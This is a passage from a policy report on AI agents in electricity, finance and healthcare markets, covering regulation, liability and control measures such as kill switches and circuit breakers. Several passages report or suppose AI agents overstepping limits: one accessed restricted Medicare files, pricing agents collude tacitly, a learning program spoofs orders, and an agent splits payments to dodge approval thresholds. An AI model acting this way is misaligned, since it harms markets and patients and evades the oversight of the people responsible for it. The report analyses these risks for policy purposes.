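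Earlier auctions are already affecting wholesale prices. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in the region cost a total of $114.50 per MWh, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without data centres' effect on capacity charges. A home that uses 10 MWh a year, close to the American average, would pay about $111 more a year if its supplier passed on the whole difference of $11.10 per MWh. How much it actually pays depends on its utility and its state's regulators, as Egan (2026) explains in *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*.

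That difference of about $11 is less than a third of the year's increase. Most of the rest came from the price of energy itself, which rose $23.47 per MWh. But the monitor's estimate may be too low, because it leaves out any effect data centres had on energy prices or transmission costs, according to Utility Dive (2026).

Households have so far paid more for power without losing it, but supply could fall behind demand. The July auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, which aims to limit shortages to one event in ten years. Two auctions earlier, the gap was about 210 MW, according to Utility Dive. PJM says it may still be able to serve everyone, but with smaller reserves and more risk.

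Power Magazine reports that only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity won a place in the auction, less than a tenth of the shortfall, although a high price should attract new power plants. PJM blamed the previous year's shortfall on a surge in data-centre demand and problems in global supply chains. Lahvis and colleagues also say that constraints outside the market keep new supply from arriving fast enough. While those constraints last, a higher price mainly raises existing plants' income.

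### Paying for data centres that nobody has built

Data centres that do not exist yet accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in charges that the market monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive. PJM has to buy capacity years ahead, so it relies on forecasts. If those forecasts are too high, customers pay for reserves they don't need.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, argued that the forecasts were far too high. Utilities had asked PJM to plan for 32,000 MW of new data centres by 2028. At about $30 billion per 1,000 MW, these would cost roughly $1 trillion in one region, far more than companies were then spending in the whole country. This argument is somewhat weaker now because Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion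 of capital spending for that year alone, although that spending is worldwide and not only on data centres. PJM's latest forecast is also well below the utilities' requests, at 21,470 MW including existing data centres.

A developer who doubts that any one utility can connect a data centre in time has a reason to apply to several, much as hospitals order too much of a scarce drug. Each utility then plans for the same data centre, so their combined forecasts can overstate electricity demand.

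### When a large new customer lowers bills

Data centres do not always make power more expensive for others. Economists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that average retail electricity prices tended to rise less in the American states where electricity use grew most between 2019 and 2024.

This is likely because a large part of every bill pays for poles, wires and plants that cost the same however much power flows. Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 million MWh, so customers pay $100 per MWh. If a new data centre uses another 2 million MWh, the same cost is spread over 12 million MWh and everyone pays about $83. If serving the data centre also requires $300 million a year in extra equipment, everyone pays about $108 instead. Bills fall as long as the extra cost stays below $200 million, which is the old price multiplied by the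 data centre's use.

This fits PJM's figures quite well. The study covers years in which many grids had spare capacity, and it ends before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Data centres can lower bills on a grid with spare capacity and raise them on one without it. The effect also depends on who pays for the new equipment, since a state can charge the data centre for it and leave other customers no worse off.

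### How states and regulators responded

In response to the price increases, Pennsylvania's governor threatened to take his state out of PJM, and pressure from other governors and the White House helped bring about a cap on capacity prices through 2029, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*. The cap protects customers but makes new plants less profitable. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" because the auctions were attracting neither new plants nor customers willing to cut their use (quoted in Howland (2026), *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

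PJM then asked federal regulators to approve a special auction to fill the gap. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reports that the auction's success depends on states shielding households from costs that others should bear. Monitoring Analytics would go further and move data centres into an auction of their own, so that they would pay for the capacity they need. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that PJM was acting "like it's business as usual". A separate auction would stop data centres from raising the price that households pay for capacity, but the two groups would still compete for the same turbines, engineers and fuel.

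A Texas law passed in 2025 requires new users of 75 MW or more to install equipment that lets grid operators cut them off when a shortage forces power cuts. A data centre covered by the law cannot avoid being cut off by paying more for electricity, so the law protects households in a way that subsidising their bills would not.

### Water and farmland

Water laws sometimes set similar priorities. California, for example, declares domestic use the highest use of water, ahead of irrigation. Data centres use water for cooling, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that those in the United States consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023. That is only about 0.1% of what the country's public water systems supply, but a single large site may strain a small town's system in a dry summer, because towns can't easily import water.

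Machines have competed with people for farmland for longer. More than a third of American maize goes to factories that make ethanol, mostly for cars, although part of it comes back as animal feed. Researchers disagree about how much this contributed to the jump in world food prices in 2007–08, which hit poor importing countries hardest. The law requires fuel companies to blend in ethanol, so price alone did not determine how the maize was used. Drivers could add to the demand for maize without intending any harm, and most probably never knew they were competing with anyone for food.

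### People, not agents, buy the electricity

People made the decisions in all these cases. Executives choose where to build a data centre, lawyers spend months negotiating its power contract, and officials approve the power lines. PJM's prices support the claim that wealthy new customers can raise the price of an essential good when supply grows slowly, even if no AI agent makes a purchase. They are not evidence that automated firms prefer to deal with one another or that boards have given up oversight.

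Data centres also sell their services to people and to companies that serve people, so a household in Ohio is in effect competing for power with everyone who uses a search engine or a chatbot. In the production web, by contrast, automated firms mostly supply each other and people no longer benefit. To tell whether the economy is moving that way, researchers would need to know how much computing serves automated firms that sell mainly to other automated firms. PJM's figures cannot show this because they record how much power a data centre uses, but not what it uses the power for.

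Households don't bid directly against data centres either. PJM buys capacity for everyone and divides the cost, so growth in total demand has raised what a household pays, but the household doesn't lose its supply to a higher bidder. Data centres could outbid households in the strict sense only in a market where each buyer secures its own power and those who can't pay go without, as Bangladesh did.

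Human buyers and public auctions also gave politicians time to react. Federal regulators approved the first price cap in April 2025, less than nine months after the capacity price jumped. Agents that signed contracts within seconds and paid in currencies that regulators couldn't trace would leave much less time. But a data centre would still need electricity delivered to it, and a new power line takes years to plan and build, however fast the buyer acts. Until the line is built, a utility can refuse the connection or attach conditions to it. Some companies already avoid the wait by installing their own gas turbines, which may need an air-pollution permit but not the utility's consent.

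## What AI is allowed to do in commerce, health and infrastructure

Most of the laws that apply to AI agents in commerce were written for people and companies, often long before such agents existed, and they cover anyone who carries out the regulated activity. For example, a company that installs its own gas turbine needs the same pollution permit whether a manager or an AI agent ordered the turbine.

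Three kinds of rule govern what an AI agent may do. *Rules on the system* set conditions for the AI, such as how its maker must manage risks. *Rules on the activity* apply to everyone who bids for electricity, trades shares or handles patients' records, whether by hand or with software. *Rules on access* determine who may use a facility, such as an exchange, a bank account or a hospital's network.

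| Where | Rule | Kind | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, general-purpose models | System | Makers of large AI models, with extra duties for the most capable ones | 2 August 2025 |
| EU | AI Act, listed high-risk uses | System | Safety components in power, gas, heating, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure; also credit scoring and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
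| EU | AI Act, regulated products | System | AI in products that already need an outside safety check | 2 August 2028 |
| EU | MiFID II (securities) | Activity | Firms that trade by algorithm | 3 January 2018 |
| EU | REMIT, as amended (wholesale energy) | Activity | Companies that trade power and gas by algorithm | 7 May 2024 |
| EU | Second Payment Services Directive | Access | Who may start a payment, and how banks verify customers | January 2018; stricter checks from September 2019 |
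| US | Market access rule (securities) | Access | Brokers' checks on orders before they reach an exchange | July 2011 |
| US | Federal energy-market rules | Activity | Bids and information in wholesale power markets | Manipulation ban since 2006 |
| US | Medical-device law | System | Software for diagnosis or treatment, but not for managing stock | Exclusion since December 2016 |
| US | Health-data law (HIPAA) | Activity | Identifiable patient records | Privacy 2003, security 2005 |
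| California | AB 325 | Activity | Shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Law on rent-setting algorithms | Activity | Landlords who coordinate rents through software | 15 December 2025 |
| UK | Rules derived from MiFID II | Activity | Firms that trade securities by algorithm | 3 January 2018 |
| UK | Transmission Constraint Licence Condition | Activity | Excessive gains by power plants when a line is full | October 2012 |
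| UK | Medical Devices Regulations | System | Software for diagnosis or treatment | June 2002 |
| UK | Payment Services Regulations | Access | Who may start a payment from a customer's account | January 2018 |

The AI Act is the only law in the table written for AI in general. The UK has no equivalent, and neither does the United States at federal level.

### What counts as a safety component

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. According to the text in Statewatch's *Annex I*, the entry on infrastructure covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not mention food, medicine or payments.

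Recital 55, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, describes safety components as systems that "directly protect the physical integrity" of infrastructure or people's health and safety, but that aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A fire alarm in a data centre fits this description, but a power-trading agent does not, since its job is to earn money.

The Act's own definition is wider, though, because it also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A badly run power trade could conceivably do that. A Mondaq article for energy executives concludes that AI systems in the energy business are often high-risk.

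The European Commission reads the list more narrowly. Lawyers at William Fry write that the Commission resisted pressure to read it broadly, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* describes an AI system that is close to a trading agent. It forecasts imbalances on the grid, for instance every 15 minutes, and market players act on the forecasts. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead them, destabilise the grid and disrupt the electricity supply. But it doesn't classify the system as high-risk, because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm.

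A trading agent's bids affect households just as indirectly, because the grid operator and its reserves stand in between. By the Commission's reasoning, the agent is probably outside the list too. But in the example a person supervises the forecasts, so it does not fully settle the case of an agent that bids without supervision. If the same software also controlled the plant's emergency shutdown, leaving it off the list would be much harder to justify.

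In the Commission's examples, a program that detects anomalies on the grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. A control room might use the same program for both purposes.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority. The Commission also says the examples in the guidelines are not exhaustive and may change.

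Language-model agents are also hard to classify, because the list depends on a system's intended use and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Under the Act, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use legally becomes its provider, with all of a maker's obligations.

Those obligations were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. AI in products such as industrial machinery has until 2 August 2028, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A system already on the market before its deadline generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities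 must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The classification may matter less for markets than the argument over it suggests. The duties for high-risk systems concern safety and people's rights, and they would not forbid an agent from asking 4,000 euros per MWh for electricity on a windless evening.

### Automated orders

Rules on automated trading have been in force for much longer. The EU's securities law, MiFID II, defines *algorithmic trading* as trading in which a computer program decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. In 2024, the EU added almost the same definition to REMIT, its law on wholesale energy trading. Neither law mentions AI, so both cover programs with fixed rules, programs that learned by trial and error, and language-model agents. The definition does not cover an agent that only recommends trades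 and leaves a person to decide whether to place them.

Companies that use algorithms to trade must tell their regulator, set limits on their orders and make sure their systems can't send erroneous ones. Regulators can ask them to describe their strategies. A company can easily do this for a program somebody wrote line by line, but if the program learns, the company may only be able to describe what it has done so far.

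In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange, whether or not AI placed it. The checks must block orders that look erroneous or that exceed a credit or capital limit. On 1 August 2012, a year after this rule took effect, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes when it was supposed to fill only 212. Knight lost more than $460 million and later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charge that its checks were inadequate.

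Controls like these are good at stopping a program that malfunctions, but do much less to stop one that works well and profits from a shortage. Suppose the owner of the 20 MW power plant in the earlier example blocks any offer above 20 MW or above the market's price cap of 4,000 euros. These limits catch a misplaced decimal point, but an offer of 20 MW at 4,000 euros passes both.

### Pricing algorithms in American states

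State laws on pricing algorithms grew out of disputes about software that recommended rents to competing landlords. California's AB 325 covers any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law makes it an offence to use or distribute such a *common pricing algorithm* as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce somebody into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to rule out in their complaint that the companies acted independently.

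The law would mostly not cover the pricing agents in the experiments on tacit collusion. Two sellers whose separate agents learn not to undercut each other share no algorithm and have no agreement. If both sellers rented the same agent, and it used data about competitors, it might well count as a common algorithm, but a court would still have to find an agreement or coercion.

The second offence is a better fit for attempts to control supply. If several filling stations used the same pricing software, a fuel depot's agent that threatened to stop deliveries unless they charged the recommended price could be coercing them. Without shared software, the case would have to rely on older competition law.

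New York also requires a shop to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but the shop may still charge that price.

### What regulators ask of banks

Regulators have so far mostly asked questions about AI agents in banking. In June 2026, American examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions checks, and to say whether they had "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The agencies relied on existing rules about models, suppliers and consumers. In April, they had announced a formal request for information, which does not itself create any duties.

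By October, the questions had become more specific. The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether banks can trace an agent's decisions afterwards and how they would shut one down. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) attributes this to people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. The regulators were still gathering information and had not prescribed anything. British authorities likewise intended to work with the industry instead of adding requirements. Euro zone supervisors asked banks to make sure they could switch AI systems off and restart them in a controlled way, and found significant gaps at some banks.

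The most detailed advice is a voluntary set of 12 "sound practices", which the Financial Stability Board published in draft in June 2026. The Board described them as a menu and did not intend to create an international standard. Four cover how a firm governs AI as a whole, six cover how it handles each use of AI from design onwards, and two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers.

The draft is most concrete about agents that move money. It suggests that firms require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, block agents from accessing payment systems directly, and record every transaction. It also proposes giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Firms should check the human supervisors too, since a supervisor who approves every recommendation unchanged may have stopped reading them.

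An agent can easily get around a per-transaction limit by accident. If transfers above 10,000 euros need approval, an agent that splits a payment into 50 transfers of 9,000 euros moves 450,000 euros without any. A firm would also need a limit on the daily total.

The board published the final version on 15 October. According to CNA, the board dropped the draft's advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and added that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* (2026) reports that banks should train and run agents in isolated environments, or otherwise limit their contact with other systems and agents. In some cases, such as health-insurance claims, a person may have to approve every decision. The people supervising agents need the authority and incentives to step in.

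The final report, as quoted by PYMNTS, also warns that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. Approving an agent once before launch is therefore not enough.

Voluntary guidance can become a de facto requirement over time. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Skadden, 2026) predicts that the Financial Stability Board's practices will influence how supervisors judge banks. But the practices are for financial firms, so they don't cover AI agents at power companies or hospitals.

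### An agent that bids a power plant's output

Suppose an agent makes the bids for the 20 MW plant and learns to ask for 4,000 euros whenever the grid cannot operate without the plant.

In the EU, an AI agent that bids in wholesale energy markets is probably not a high-risk AI system, but its owner must notify the energy regulators and keep the required controls. Whether its bids amount to manipulation depends on the definitions in REMIT, the EU regulation on wholesale energy markets. Non-binding guidance from ACER, the EU's energy regulator, lists withholding capacity as one possible form of manipulation.

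Competition law also forbids a dominant company to abuse its position, whether a person or an AI sets its prices. But it is hard to show that a small plant is dominant. An owner with only this plant profits from asking for the price cap once the plant is indispensable for about 44 hours a year, a tenth of the time that Germany's competition authority treats as a sign of dominance.

American grid operators can intervene before the price is set. PJM, the largest of them, uses a *three-pivotal-supplier test* when a transmission line is full. The test checks whether the bottleneck could be relieved without the plant's owner and the two largest other suppliers. If it couldn't, PJM can replace the owner's offer with one based on cost, which may include a margin of 10%. If the three plants in the example were the only ones behind a full line, the offer would fall from 4,000 euros to 22, regardless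 of the agent's reasons or speed. Because the test is designed for bottlenecks, it gives less protection when the whole region is short of power.

In the UK, power companies' licences forbid them to obtain an "excessive benefit" from a transmission line being full. This rule applies to the result of a bid, so an AI agent could not get around it by finding a new kind of bid, but the regulator has to decide afterwards what is excessive.

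### An agent that buys drugs for a hospital

The second agent buys medicine and has learned to order double when supplies seem short. No AI-specific rule covers it. The AI Act's infrastructure entry does not include medicine, and European medical-device law does not apply because the agent neither diagnoses nor treats anyone. In the United States, Congress explicitly excluded software for a health facility's "inventory management" from the definition of a medical device.

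If the agent reads patients' records to predict demand, health-data law requires the hospital to restrict what the agent sees and to have a suitable contract with any outside company that runs it. These requirements do not apply if the agent uses only ward totals that identify nobody.

The rules on buying medicine are mostly about safety. American hospitals may buy prescription drugs only from authorised suppliers, which stops an agent buying from a counterfeiter but does not limit how much it orders. EU law requires public hospitals to put large contracts out to tender except in cases of extreme urgency, which may well include a severe shortage.

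American law requires distributors of controlled substances such as morphine to identify orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern and report suspicious ones to the Drug Enforcement Administration. The rule is meant to keep opioids out of the illegal market, but distributors following it would also flag a hospital whose AI agent suddenly doubled its morphine order. The rule doesn't cover intravenous fluids, so the agent could double its order for those without any such check.

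The United States can also forbid hoarding. Under the Defense Production Act, once the government designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more than they reasonably need. In March 2020, it designated protective masks, ventilators and some drugs 12 days after declaring a national emergency over Covid-19. During a similar delay, agents that reorder every minute could empty a warehouse on the first day.

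A hospital's agent, like a human buyer, is therefore free to inflate its orders for most medicines. Usually only the supplier's own allocation rule limits this.

### An agent that moves a household's savings

A household tells an agent to keep its savings wherever they earn the most. Here the important rules concern access to the account.

EU banks normally have to verify a customer with two independent proofs, such as a password and a phone, before an online payment. The check for each payment is tied to its amount and recipient, so an agent can't reuse it for a different transfer. But a bank may skip the check for recipients on a list the customer has approved. If a household puts its accounts at five banks on such lists, its agent could move money among them many times after one round of consent.

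The UK already has a system that AI agents could use to move customers' money. Since 2022, its largest banks have had to let customers authorise a licensed firm to transfer money between their own accounts, within limits the customer agrees to in advance. Those limits could also slow a bank run. If a million customers each hold £10,000 at a bank and have agreed to a maximum of £1,000 a month, their agents can withdraw at most £1 billion in the first month, instead of £10 billion.

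A company that offers such a service needs a licence, but a customer who runs an agent on a home computer is not offering a service to anyone. If the customer gives the agent the password, the bank sees an ordinary login. The customer may be breaking the bank's terms, and the bank may block the agent. Blocking it would be lawful in many cases, but would leave the customer without the service they wanted.

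Courts are still deciding whether an AI agent needs a platform's permission as well as the customer's. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shops through customers' Amazon accounts, over access that the customers had allowed but Amazon had not. If platforms can refuse agents that customers choose, a large platform could block rivals' agents as well as dangerous ones.

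### Files on a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without having been granted access. The rules on trading, pricing and purchasing did not apply because the agent bought and ordered nothing, but it breached confidentiality at a service that the whole country uses.

Laws against unauthorised computer access cover such access by AI agents in principle, but legislators wrote them with human intruders in mind. The Australian offence of accessing restricted data requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. An agent's owner may not have intended the access or known about it.

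A breach can also interrupt the service. An operator that finds an intruder may have to take a portal offline to see what else the intruder reached, and patients could then wait longer for their refunds. The Financial Stability Board advises firms to restrict an agent's contact with outside systems until they are confident it is safe. That advice would suit this risk well, but it is addressed to banks and insurers.

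### Are neutral rules enough?

Many financial firms and regulators prefer rules that apply regardless of the technology used. GFMA (2026), a lobby group for large financial firms, asked the Financial Stability Board to keep its practices "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral". GFMA's members would pay for stricter rules, but there are good arguments for the position. A rule about erroneous orders applied to Knight's old-fashioned software and will apply to an agent. A rule that covered only AI would give companies a reason to call their programs something else, and it would let human traders do things that agents may not.

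*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents undermine an assumption behind neutral rules, which hold a firm responsible because its staff can foresee and control the risks. Much of the knowledge needed to do so is held by the company that trained the model or the one that adapted it, and they might not share it. Some risks appear only when the parts are combined. Checking a firm's conduct afterwards is also a poor way to manage risk. The paper proposes keeping the user primarily responsible but also regulating those who develop and adapt AI. Microsoft funded the work, though the proposal would put more duties on companies like Microsoft.

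The EU already requires the makers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. These duties might cover a model that tended to exploit shortages, but only if the effect were large enough to count as systemic. The maker would also have to assess that risk without seeing the markets in which its customers use the model.

Consumer law has a similar weakness. Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, point out that rules on advertising and disclosure assume a person who reads and deliberates. New York's notice about personalised prices does little if an agent completes the purchase and the customer never sees the notice. Bartholomew and Becher propose labels showing which sellers an agent favours, a right to take one's data to a competing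 agent, and an "off button". They are mostly concerned with taste, identity and the power of retail platforms, but the labels would also help a patient whose agent chooses a pharmacy.

The three test cases favour the neutral view for electricity, where PJM's test and the British licence condition both apply to an agent without mentioning AI. The hospital case shows that a neutral rule can cover an agent only where there is a rule for people, and for most medicines nobody limits a human buyer's order either. That gap has little to do with technology, so new AI law would be a roundabout way to fix it. A purchase limit during declared shortages would bind both human buyers and agents.

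Agents that work across several sectors are a better argument for new forms of oversight. Suppose a medicine wholesaler uses one agent to buy drugs and manage the electricity for its cold stores. When electricity prices are very high one evening, the agent sells some of that electricity back, and the stores become too warm. The rules on distributing medicine already require it to be kept at the right temperature, so the wholesaler has broken the law whether a person or an agent sold the power. But the energy regulator sees only a sensible sale at a time when the grid needed electricity, and the medicines inspector, who may visit once every few years, has no reason to look at the wholesaler's electricity trades.

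## Who is responsible, and what can stop an agent in time

A wholesaler whose agent lets medicine get too warm has broken the storage rules, whatever anyone intended. Offences that depend on intent are much harder to apply to an agent that found a harmful strategy on its own.

### Offences that depend on intention

| Offence | What the authorities have to prove about intention |
|---|---|
| Completed market manipulation, EU | Nothing, since a false signal or an artificial price is enough |
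| Attempted manipulation of energy markets, EU | An intention to mislead or to distort the price |
| Serious market manipulation as a crime, EU | Intention |
| Energy-market manipulation, US | Knowing, intentional or reckless conduct |
| Spoofing in futures markets, US | An intention, when placing an order, to cancel it before it trades |
| Attempted monopolisation, US | A specific intention to gain a monopoly |
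| Price-fixing, EU and US | No particular motive, but an agreement or other coordination between companies |

Spoofing shows the difficulty. Suppose a reinforcement-learning program has 100 contracts to sell. It places an order to buy 5,000 at a slightly lower price, and other traders mistake this for real demand and raise their bids. The program then sells its 100 contracts and cancels the big order. It has learned only that this sequence earns more than selling straight away. Its records would show that it nearly always cancels, but honest traders who quote prices all day also cancel most of their orders. Under the law, spoofing depends on the purpose of the order when it was placed, and the only purpose any person had was to make money.

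Prosecutors have an easier task where recklessness is enough for a conviction. An owner who knows that a program might deceive the market and runs it anyway is reckless, even without wanting the deception. The owner can still be honestly surprised the first time a strategy appears, but this excuse should get weaker as evidence accumulates. After the vending-machine experiments, a company that tells an agent only to maximise profit will struggle to claim that nobody could have expected it to collude.

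### Evidence without emails

Investigators usually prove collusion with messages and meetings. Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, who co-wrote the study of trading programs that learn to hold back, says this approach fails with AI agents because they learn the best strategy over time. According to Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site summarising a Euronews report, he wants stronger regulation and notes that even basic data on the use of AI in trading are missing.

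In July 2026, Goldstein went further, saying that algorithms can "coordinate on a manipulative path of prices" and create bubbles that end in crashes, according to Koranyi and Canepa's *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet*. This would be much worse than trading too little, but the article doesn't describe the evidence for his claim. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, calls manipulation by AI "a realistic concern", according to UNN's *Manipulation in financial markets*, but has no specific information or statistics showing that it already happens.

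Filippo Annunziata, a professor of financial law at Bocconi University, thinks the EU's Market Abuse Regulation and MiFID II are still adequate. In his view, supervisors need better tools to find manipulation, and developers should build automatic cut-offs into trading agents that stop the agents before there is a risk of manipulation.

Annunziata and Goldstein disagree less than it seems, because one is mainly discussing the law and the other detection. Annunziata's argument holds for completed manipulation, which EU law defines largely by its effects, but it doesn't help with tacit collusion. A supervisor with perfect tools would see exactly what the colluding agents were doing and still have no offence to charge. A built-in cut-off also has to detect manipulation. It could easily stop an agent that cancels thousands of orders a minute, but would probably let through a power plant's offer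 at the price cap, which looks like any other offer.

Investigators can rerun a trading program under past market conditions to see what it would have done if a rival had cut its price, which they cannot do with a human trader. Tran and Yu's test for punishment worked in much the same way. But the company must have kept the program and its data, and if the program used a language model, the supplier may have replaced the model since.

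### Four ways to assign responsibility

The simplest rule is to treat whatever the agent does as the firm's own act. The other party to a contract then knows who is bound by it, and the firm cannot blame its software. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. If a hospital that normally orders 60 units of a drug suddenly orders 3,460, the supplier should realise that something is wrong, but an order for 120 may not be unusual enough to alert it.

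The main difficulty is that attributing the agent's acts to the firm does not also give the firm a guilty mind, because the agent has none. Attribution therefore works well for contracts and for offences defined by their effects, but badly for the others in the table.

Another approach is to punish the firm for failing to supervise the agent. Investigators can then ask whether managers set limits, read the reports and acted on them, and can ignore the question of the agent's intent. British financial regulation already holds named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm's business. But a failure to supervise is harder to establish when managers could not have foreseen the error. Reed and colleagues cite legal research arguing that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent. A language model's account of its own reasoning may not provide that transparency, because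 it may be untrue. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, also warns that regulators may be unable to identify who was responsible for an AI's decision.

*Liability without fault* avoids these questions by making the firm pay for harm even if it was careful. Victims don't have to prove what anyone knew, and the firm has a reason to consider how much freedom its agent needs. But someone has to define harm in a way that excludes high prices during a real shortage.

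It is also hard to decide how much the owner should pay. In the earlier example, the owner of the 20 MW plant gained 39,600 euros from an hour at the price cap, while customers paid 397,000 euros more, mostly to its rivals. Making the owner return its own gain seems fair even if nobody was at fault. But if the owner of such a small plant had to pay the whole 397,000 euros, it could decide to close a plant that the grid needs.

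Finally, the law could hold the developer liable. Thousands of firms may use the same model, so a single correction by its maker could prevent harm in many markets. The EU's revised product-liability law takes a step toward this by treating software as a product and making manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and covers injuries and damage to people's property, but not an electricity bill that was too high. A patient harmed by a drug shortage would still have to show that the purchasing software was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

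Developers know their models' weaknesses but often don't know what customers use them for. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* explains that AI suppliers typically limit their liability in their contracts to the fees paid and exclude indirect losses such as lost production. Under those terms, a manufacturer that pays 50,000 euros a year for an agent whose mistake costs it 2 million can recover at most 2.5% of the loss. To recover even that, it has to work out whether the model, the data, the configuration or its own lack of oversight was to blame.

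A combination would probably work better than any one of these. The firm could be bound by its agent's contracts and have to return unjustified gains regardless of fault, while fines would depend on how well it supervised the agent. Developers would be responsible for flaws that customers could not reasonably have found. In *AI in capital markets*, the Dutch markets regulator (AFM) wants supervisors to settle such standards before firms use AI trading agents on a large scale.

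All of this happens after the damage is done. JPMorgan settled almost three years after its bids began, and a refund that late would not help a patient who needed medicine within a week.

### Halting a market

A *circuit breaker* halts trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. American exchanges pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The rule is meant to keep selling from causing more selling. It takes effect within moments, but only after prices have already fallen 7%. During a halt, nobody can sell, including people who urgently need cash, and trouble can spread to markets that are still open, as it did when the pound crashed in 2016.

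Critics argue that circuit breakers can cause the panic they are supposed to prevent. If traders expect trading to halt when prices fall 7%, those who want to sell have a reason to do so at 6%. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

The best-known evidence for this comes from China. In January 2016, its exchanges began pausing trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5%, and closing for the day when it fell 7%. Trading ended early on the first day. On the fourth day, the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% only a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

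American exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Prices did not reach the second limit on any of those days. Exchanges and trading firms later reviewed the pauses and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. The reviewers were partly judging their own system, and nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. The comparison with China is still informative. Traders there had good reason to rush, because only two percentage points separated a short pause from being locked in until the next day. In the United States, the second limit was six points below the first and led only to another short pause.

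The evidence suggests that a circuit breaker's design matters more than whether a market has one. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause was enough to bring buyers back. But these cases are limited evidence about learning agents. A program that has trained through several halts might learn the advantage of selling just before one, even if its owner doesn't know about the magnet effect.

Breeden has asked whether markets need a similar safeguard for AI, one that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for the Bank of England's simulations, not as a proposal. Such a halt could stop many agents from making the same mistake, whichever firm owned them.

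How quickly a halt could stop trading agents would depend on how it worked. A halt triggered by prices would be an ordinary circuit breaker. If the halt targeted a particular model, someone would first have to identify the fault and find out which firms used that model, which could easily take longer than the crash. A targeted halt would leave other traders free to buy, but it would also remove any buyers that relied on the model. Switching off an agent would also leave its positions open, so a person would have to take them over during the crash.

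### Limits and approvals

A *position limit* caps how many contracts one trader may hold. It is meant to stop a trader, whether a person or an AI agent, from cornering a market by buying most of the goods available for delivery. For contracts on 25 physical commodities, including wheat and natural gas, American rules generally allow a trader to hold no more than a quarter of the deliverable supply as delivery approaches. If a broker's software checks the limit before each order, it can block an order that would exceed it. Otherwise, the exchange may not notice a breach until the end of the day.

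But the limit applies to each trader separately, so it does little against correlated behaviour. If 100,000 tonnes of wheat are available, five unconnected agents can each hold 20,000 tonnes, and together hold all of it, without breaking a limit of 25,000. Limits can also obstruct a miller who needs a large position to secure next month's wheat, so regulators grant exemptions and then have to police them. Position limits don't usually cover ordinary purchases, so they would not stop a hospital's agent from emptying a warehouse.

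Human approval can stop an agent in time. Foley & Lardner advise manufacturers to require a person's approval when an agent's decision exceeds a set value or quantity, or changes a delivery route. They consider this urgent because companies already give agents a lot of freedom. They report that Flexport's agents run about 40% of its freight-forwarding operations on their own.

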